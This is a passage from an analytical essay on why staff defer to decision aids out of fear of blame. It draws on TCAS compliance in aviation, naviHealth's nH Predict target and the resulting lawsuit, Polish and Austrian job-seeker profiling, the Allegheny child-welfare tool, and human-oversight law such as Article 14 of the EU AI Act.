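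Part of the gap between 11% and 62% comes from how the researchers measured compliance. The 38% figure describes what aircraft were doing eight seconds after the advisory. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS advises a descent. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then manoeuvres as the training manuals recommend needs nearly ten seconds in all to reach an acceptable rate of descent. A strict test at eight seconds would count this pilot as non-compliant.

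Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a more lenient method that allows for such cases. FlightGlobal reports that about half of pilots still failed to reach the required rate after an advisory to climb or descend, despite a margin the analysis called "generous".

Pilots may also be unaware of some of their mistakes, or unwilling to report them. In the survey, only 6% of those who had not followed an advisory said they had flown in the opposite direction. According to IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, the radar study found opposite manoeuvres in 34% of all cases. Radar also records movements that a pilot is already correcting, so these figures don't show how many pilots deliberately did the opposite.

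The most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory was that they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it (45%). Another 15% said the advisory had ended before they could respond, 11% were close to the ground, 5% were on a parallel approach to another aircraft, and 5% did not trust TCAS. The survey's analysts considered about 38% of these cases potentially legitimate. They did not accept seeing the traffic as a valid reason, and it accounted for about 70% of the remaining cases.

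These pilots thought they had better information than the aid, like doctors who override an alert because they know the patient. Sometimes they were probably right. Nearly half of the unfollowed advisories came below 3,000 feet, where pilots can often see other aircraft approaching the same airport. But a pilot may misjudge the other aircraft's path or be watching the wrong one. In the radar study, following an advisory correctly increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, while responding incorrectly reduced it.

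*TCAS RA Survey* lists two incidents from 2011 in which crews ignored an advisory to climb. In one, a Finnair crew kept descending and said they had the other aircraft in sight throughout. The other aircraft's crew had correctly begun to descend, and TCAS had to change their advisory to a climb. In the second incident, the pilots, both managers at the German airline Hahn Air, followed a controller's clearance to descend, much as the Tupolev's crew had done nine years earlier. They passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of an Airbus. The investigators could not explain why such an experienced crew had broken their company's procedures.

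Surprise and lack of practice may explain some of these failures. Blajev and Drozdowski found that 54% of pilots who had followed their advisory had trained with unannounced advisories, compared with 42% of pilots who had not followed theirs. This is only a correlation, but training with unannounced advisories is probably closer to a real flight.

### Who has to explain

A pilot who follows a TCAS advisory against a controller's instruction need only tell the controller as soon as workload allows. The controller must then not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During the manoeuvre, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. A pilot who ignores the advisory has to show that following it would have endangered the aircraft.

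Under American guidance from 2001, which BFU quotes, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation". In the blame model, such a rule raises *O*, the blame for wrongly overriding the aid. The protection for pilots who deviate from a controller's clearance lowers *F*, the blame for wrongly following the aid.

Captains may override TCAS in an emergency. The manufacturer's guide required them to follow an advisory "unless invoking" what it called emergency pilot authority. American regulations let a captain break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires, but the regulator can then ask for a written report. A captain who deviates therefore has the burden of showing that there was an emergency.

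Regulators have also tried to remove pilots' most common excuse for not following an advisory, which is that they could see the other aircraft. EASA's *SIB 2013-11R1*, a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, recommends that flight manuals not accept a sighting as grounds for any action that might contradict an advisory. A pilot who relied on eyesight could then not cite the manual in support.

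Pilots who follow an advisory still have to report it. The Boeing's operator required a written report of every advisory, and *ACAS Regulation and Procedures* quotes an older European rule that also required one. Under the rule Jones and colleagues tested, by contrast, people could avoid explaining themselves by agreeing with the aid. Still, a report that describes following the rule is much easier for a pilot to write than one that justifies breaking it.

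Airlines can also find departures from procedure that nobody reports. In flight-data monitoring, they download recordings from routine flights and use software to flag those that went outside set limits. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* explains how to use such data to check responses to TCAS. A pilot who ignores an advisory without incident might otherwise never have to explain it, but an airline that monitors this data may ask why.

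International standards require flight-data programmes to be non-punitive, and the pilot survey's analysts recommended using the data to give feedback to crews and training organisations. But pilots may not believe that they will go unpunished. In the radar study, airline pilots generally complied better than business, cargo and military pilots. Closer monitoring or better training might help explain the difference, but Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate causes.

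These rules and records show how following an aid becomes the easier choice to defend, but not that pilots follow TCAS for that reason. Few studies have directly tested what pilots believe about their evaluators. A simulator study could test this by varying whether the pilots' airline would see the recording.

Automation may make the question less important. ICAO's *RSA11 TCAS*, a regional safety advisory, recommends that operators of Airbus aircraft make the most of a mode that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. The pilot can then comply without touching the controls and must intervene to depart from the TCAS advisory.

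### When a crew could catch the mistake

Compulsory compliance is harder to defend when the crew has the time and evidence to detect an error. The best-known example is *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), an early NASA simulator study in which most pilots with an automated checklist followed its advice to shut down the wrong engine, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it.

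The experiment is more than 30 years old, and modern displays differ from those it tested. It also did not vary whether the pilots were accountable, so it can't show whether any of them followed the checklist to protect themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied accountability, but they tested students who were held accountable only for performing well.

The right rule depends on what the crew can see. Suppose that a checklist identifies the correct engine in 95 of 100 fires, and that the instruments reveal the mistake in four of the other five. Crews who always follow the checklist will shut down the wrong engine five times. Crews who check the instruments will make that mistake once, plus each time they misread the instruments and reject correct advice. Checking is better if such misreadings happen fewer than four times. At Überlingen, by contrast, neither crew could have worked out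 which way to go by looking out of the window.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe how American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq War in 2003, killing three airmen. According to investigations the paper cites, the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. It is unclear from this account whether the operators trusted the system or were afraid to override it, but they had information that could have justified an override.

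### Policies on flying by hand

Airlines also decide how much pilots should use automation on ordinary flights. Some have told crews to use as much of it as possible. In the early 1990s Delta instead expected its pilots to be proficient at every level of automation and to choose the one that suited the situation. If a pilot strays from the assigned altitude while flying by hand, a policy of maximum automation requires the pilot to explain the decision to switch off the autopilot as well as the mistake, while under a policy like Delta's the pilot may have to explain only the mistake.

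In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions were suitable, because it worried that pilots were losing practice. It had found an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automated systems could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. This advice makes manual flying easier to defend, but pilots will probably pay more attention to what happens to colleagues who try it than to the advice.

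Following a TCAS advisory can require manual flying. The Boeing's captain had to switch off the autopilot and push the control column forward within seconds. A policy that made pilots reluctant to fly by hand could therefore leave them less prepared to comply with an advisory.

### Blame for following and for adapting

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argued in *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail* (2003) that procedures can put people in a double bind. If they stick to a procedure that doesn't fit the situation and an accident follows, others can blame them for being inflexible. If they adapt it and the adaptation fails, others can blame them for not following it. Dekker recommends that organisations study why practice departs from procedure and help people learn when and how to adapt.

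The Tupolev's captain was in a similar position. He followed the controller's instruction to descend, which was in principle binding, and BFU listed the continued descent against the TCAS advisory among the immediate causes of the accident. If he had climbed and hit a third aircraft, investigators could have pointed to the passage in his manual that gave priority to air traffic control. BFU also listed the contradictory rules as a cause, and its stated purpose was to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, but a court or newspaper might have been less careful about blaming him.

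The current rule removes that conflict by giving TCAS priority over the controller. The captain keeps some discretion because the rule still has an exception for advisories that would endanger the aircraft. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* also leaves captains responsible for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision. A captain who fears that the aircraft will stall if it climbs still has about five seconds to decide whether the exception applies, and could face blame for either choice.

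## Workplace targets, override forms and supervisors

Aviation rules require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory over a controller's instruction. Few employers have a written rule that staff must follow a decision aid over their own judgment, and many tell staff that the aid is only a guide. Staff can still infer what their employer prefers from the figures in their performance reviews and from which decisions require a written reason or a supervisor's approval.

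### A target based on the prediction

nH Predict estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of 6 million earlier patients, then projects a discharge date. A company called naviHealth uses it to manage care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer in that market, bought naviHealth in 2020.

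Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set a target for naviHealth's care coordinators, the nurses and therapists who follow each patient's recovery. In 2022, their patients' stays were supposed to come within 3% of the days nH Predict had projected. The margin narrowed to 1% in 2023. The target applied to the combined stays of all a coordinator's patients, so under the 1% margin, ten patients projected to stay a total of 100 days could stay up to 101.

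This leaves a coordinator some freedom, because one patient can stay longer if another goes home early. The 2023 figure also counted patients who left early because they had to return to hospital, so one patient's relapse could offset another's extra week.

But 1% is a very small margin. Suppose a coordinator has 27 patients, each projected to stay 17 days. The projections are right on average, but the time patients need varies with a standard deviation of 8 days. The projected total is 459 days, and the margin is less than 5. By chance, the actual total would typically miss the projection by about 40 days. A coordinator who let everyone stay as long as they needed would exceed the target about 46% of the time. To stay reliably within the target, the coordinator would have to send patients home earlier than the tool projected.

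The documents show that the target existed, but the claim that staff risked punishment for missing it comes from former employees. The table separates the main kinds of evidence.

| Question | Internal documents | Former staff | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important was the target? | Listed among coordinators' performance goals | Supervisors concentrated on it | One of several measures, never used alone to judge an employee |
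| What happened to people who missed it? | Monthly results in a presentation to staff | Discipline, possibly dismissal | Supervisors looked into the reasons |
| Did the tool decide coverage? | Training material told staff to cite its projections when nursing homes objected | In practice, often | No, physicians applied Medicare's criteria |

Amber Lynch, the only one of the three former coordinators in the November 2023 story to give her name, said naviHealth had fired her for failing to meet performance goals, including this target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her dismissal doesn't show what would have happened if she had missed only the target. She and the others said they knew patients needed more time but hesitated to ask for it. This is unusually direct evidence of defensive deference, since the former staff reported both what they believed and what they did, but it comes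 from a handful of people, some of whom had reason to resent the company.

Other staff disagreed openly instead of deferring. In internal messages from 2021, coordinators complained that physicians had ended coverage for patients on intravenous antibiotics whom the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. If the complaints were accurate, the coordinators' superiors had overruled them, and colleagues who saw this could reasonably have concluded that asking was pointless.

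Appeals could have shown coordinators where the tool was wrong, but an appeal typically added several days to a patient's stay, and former staff said managers wanted to know what had gone wrong when a patient appealed. An early discharge could therefore also count against a coordinator, though mainly because the patient had resisted it.

A target like this can work like the penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess considered for every override, even one that proves right. The blame model can include it as a fixed cost *w*. The deference threshold then becomes:

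(*L* + *aF* − *w*) / (2*L* + *a*(*F* + *O*))

With *L*, *F*, *O* and *a* all at 1, so that the audience treats both mistakes alike, the threshold is 0.50 when *w* is 0 and 0.25 when *w* is 1. It falls to zero when *w* is 2, where even someone certain the aid is wrong gains nothing by overriding it. Because naviHealth's target was an aggregate, *w* would have been small for a coordinator with days to spare and large for one already over the limit. Two patients with the same needs could then get different decisions depending on who else was on their coordinator's list.

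### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and disciplined employees who deviated from it. It cites STAT for the 1% target. It also alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, on the grounds that more than 90% of the denials patients challenged were reversed.

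That figure can't show how often the tool is wrong, because most people never appeal and those with a strong case are more likely to. The complaint puts the share who appeal at about 0.2%, a number it takes from research on a different kind of health insurance. Across Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise care in advance, and insurers or reviewers overturned more than 80% of the refusals appealed (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). Many denials were evidently wrong, but neither figure covers patients who went home without appealing.

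UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest reply in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the company, coordinators may approve care but never deny it. If they can't establish that a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who decide without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to help set when they review a patient's coverage, though the company maintains that they set the schedule by their own clinical judgment.

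Even on this account, the tool could influence denials. A coordinator who fears missing a target can refer a patient to a physician instead of approving another week, and the physician sees only the cases that coordinators refer. Ross and Herman also found records from 2019 in which a naviHealth physician cited the tool's estimate of 16.6 days when arguing that an 85-year-old woman no longer qualified for care. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, and the woman had a different insurer.

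In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, left open whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage, but required it to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated and disciplined the coordinators. These documents could show what happened to coordinators who missed the target much better than interviews could. The order also cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The increase could have come from the tool, stricter reviewers or both.

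In September, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied the complaint's whole paragraph about the target and the discipline. A company spokesperson had told STAT in 2023 that the 1% target was one of several measures, so the dispute seems to be mainly about the target's purpose and the consequences of missing it.

The case is still far from a verdict. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the magistrate judge, Elkins (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one of the earlier deadlines and asked both sides to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later.

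### Explaining only the overrides

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor interviewed the person and entered the answers, and the system calculated a profile that determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, could get very little. The counsellor could accept the profile without explanation but had to enter a justification to change it.

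Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Niklas (2019), in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*, lists among their reasons a lack of time, a belief that the process was objective, and fear of repercussions from supervisors. Only the last of these is defensive deference. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, also attribute the rarity of overrides to the policy itself, the way job centres organised the work, the counsellors' professional position and the technology.

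The low override rate had several causes, so it is hard to say how much the justification rule contributed. In the model, writing a reason is another fixed burden. If a busy counsellor puts that burden at 0.4, and everything else is set to 1, the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.40. That change would matter only in close cases, and it seems unlikely to produce an override rate below 1% on its own. Kentucky's judges also had to give reasons only when they overrode, and they overrode often, though a two-word reason was enough.

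The written reason may matter more for what it signals than for the time it takes. Because the blank box appears only after an override, the counsellor can infer that someone may want to know why, and that no one will ask about the other 169 cases. Jones and colleagues' experiment on justifying disagreement could not separate the effect of the signal from that of the effort either.

### Asking a supervisor

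In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, for the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. An investigation is the default for the highest scores, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close the report instead.

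De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score it displayed was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could check this because a technical fault had made the system miscalculate some of its inputs for a time, so that it showed workers scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been. If supervision had mainly produced deference, workers should have followed high scores whether or not the scores were right.

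This is good evidence that workers used other information and were willing to act on it. They didn't know about the fault, so they must have noticed that some scores didn't fit the allegations or the family's history. But the study didn't measure what workers expected their supervisors to think, and some may still have followed scores they doubted.

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed workers at the same agency for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Workers drew on case details the tool didn't consider and on their own sense of its limits, but they also described pressure from the organisation over how they used it. The two studies are compatible, because a worker may override an obviously wrong score but follow the tool in a doubtful case to avoid another disagreement on record.

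Approval can also make an override safer for the worker, because a supervisor who agrees to close a report shares responsibility for the decision. Suppose that blame for a wrong override is 4 and everything else is 1, which gives a threshold of 0.29. If asking a supervisor adds a burden of 0.2 in time and awkwardness but halves the blame, the threshold rises to 0.36, and the worker overrides more often. This depends on the supervisor being willing to approve overrides. Former naviHealth staff said their supervisors usually asked why the patient had not gone home on time.

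### What an override rate can show

Very different workplaces can produce the same override rate, so a rate of 0.58% doesn't prove that nobody was really checking. Suppose two offices each override 1 case in 100. In the first, the aid is wrong once in 100 cases and the staff catch the mistake. In the second, it is wrong 20 times, and the staff notice 15 of the mistakes but dare to correct only one. The second office has a serious problem with defensive deference that the override rate doesn't reveal.

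The rate also misses disagreement that staff express in other ways or never express. A Polish counsellor who thought a profile was wrong could have entered some of the interview answers differently so that the system calculated a better one, and the record would show agreement. If a naviHealth coordinator wanted an extension but never asked for one, the record would not show it.

As the drug alerts show, high override rates don't rule out defensive deference either, because staff may override the easy cases and defer in the ones that frighten them. The Allegheny study is more informative because it compares responses to correct and incorrect scores. An employer could do something similar by having independent experts review a random sample of cases, including those where staff agreed with the aid, and asking staff in confidence which decisions they would have made differently. It could also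 test whether a form causes deference by removing the form for a randomly chosen half of its staff and checking whether they correct more of the aid's mistakes.

### Laws that rely on a human decision

Many laws allow an organisation to use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person makes the final one. Medicare's regulator takes roughly this position on nH Predict and similar tools. It told STAT that an insurer may use a prediction to help estimate a length of stay, but can't end care on the prediction alone and must first have a qualified clinician reassess the patient. An insurer could formally comply and still give its clinicians a target that makes it hard to depart from the prediction.

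In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Green argues that the promise of oversight also makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and shifts responsibility for the results onto front-line staff. Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval.

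The Allegheny workers caught some of the tool's mistakes, which partly answers Green's general pessimism about human oversight. But the county knew they had caught them only because researchers later reconstructed the correct scores. Green's demand for evidence seems right even if the pessimism is too strong.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly questions the assumption that putting a person into an automated process is enough to make it safe. A reviewer also needs the time, information and authority to disagree. Authority is the hardest to check from outside, because an employer can grant it in a manual but use performance reviews to discourage people from exercising it.

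Austria's employment service planned a system to sort job seekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. The data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020. EU law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the service argued that its counsellors would have the final say. In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that a counsellor's final say doesn't by itself take a system outside that restriction. The restriction depends on whether the calculated result largely determines what the counsellor does. The court sent the case back to the Federal Administrative Court, which ruled in September 2025.

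A test of this kind makes targets, forms and supervisors legally relevant. Counsellors who accept nearly every result because it is nearly always sensible are still deciding, but if they accept it because an override brings a meeting with the manager, the algorithm has in effect decided. A court would need evidence about working conditions to distinguish the two cases, and it would have to predict those conditions for a system that is not yet in full use.

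Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Another article will require organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as employment and public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

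Article 14 mentions automation bias but not fear of blame, which needs a different remedy. Training naviHealth coordinators to be more sceptical of nH Predict would have done little for those who were already sceptical but worried about the target. Regulators could use the delay to decide what counts as real authority. They might ask organisations for any performance measures that depend on agreement with the system, and for records of what happened to staff who overrode it, much as the Minnesota court has done.

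### Reasons for agreeing

An apparently simple remedy is to require a reason for every decision, including agreement. In the model, both choices then take the same effort to write up, so the Polish counsellor's threshold would go back from 0.40 to 0.50. Overrides would also no longer look like the only decisions that need explaining.

The evidence that this rule improves decisions is weak. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, it avoided the push towards agreement but didn't improve performance with the aid. People can also satisfy the rule without thinking by writing that the result is consistent with the file, and staff with 40 cases probably would.

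It would take less work to ask for reasons in a random sample of cases and to tell staff about this beforehand, without suggesting which decision the reviewer prefers. These conditions are close to those under which Lerner and Tetlock found accountability most likely to encourage self-critical thinking. This approach would work better still if staff recorded their own view before seeing the aid's, because the reviewer could then see whether they had formed one.

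If the standard is sound, an employer may want to keep a rule that requires reasons only for departing from it, as with the prompt that made clinicians justify unnecessary antibiotics. Requiring reasons for agreement as well doesn't change the blame that follows a mistake. If blame is 1 for wrongly following the aid and 4 for wrongly overriding it, the threshold is 0.29 whether staff explain every decision or none. To raise it, the employer would have to treat the two mistakes more evenly. At naviHealth, that would have meant asking about patients who went home too soon as often as about those who stayed too long.
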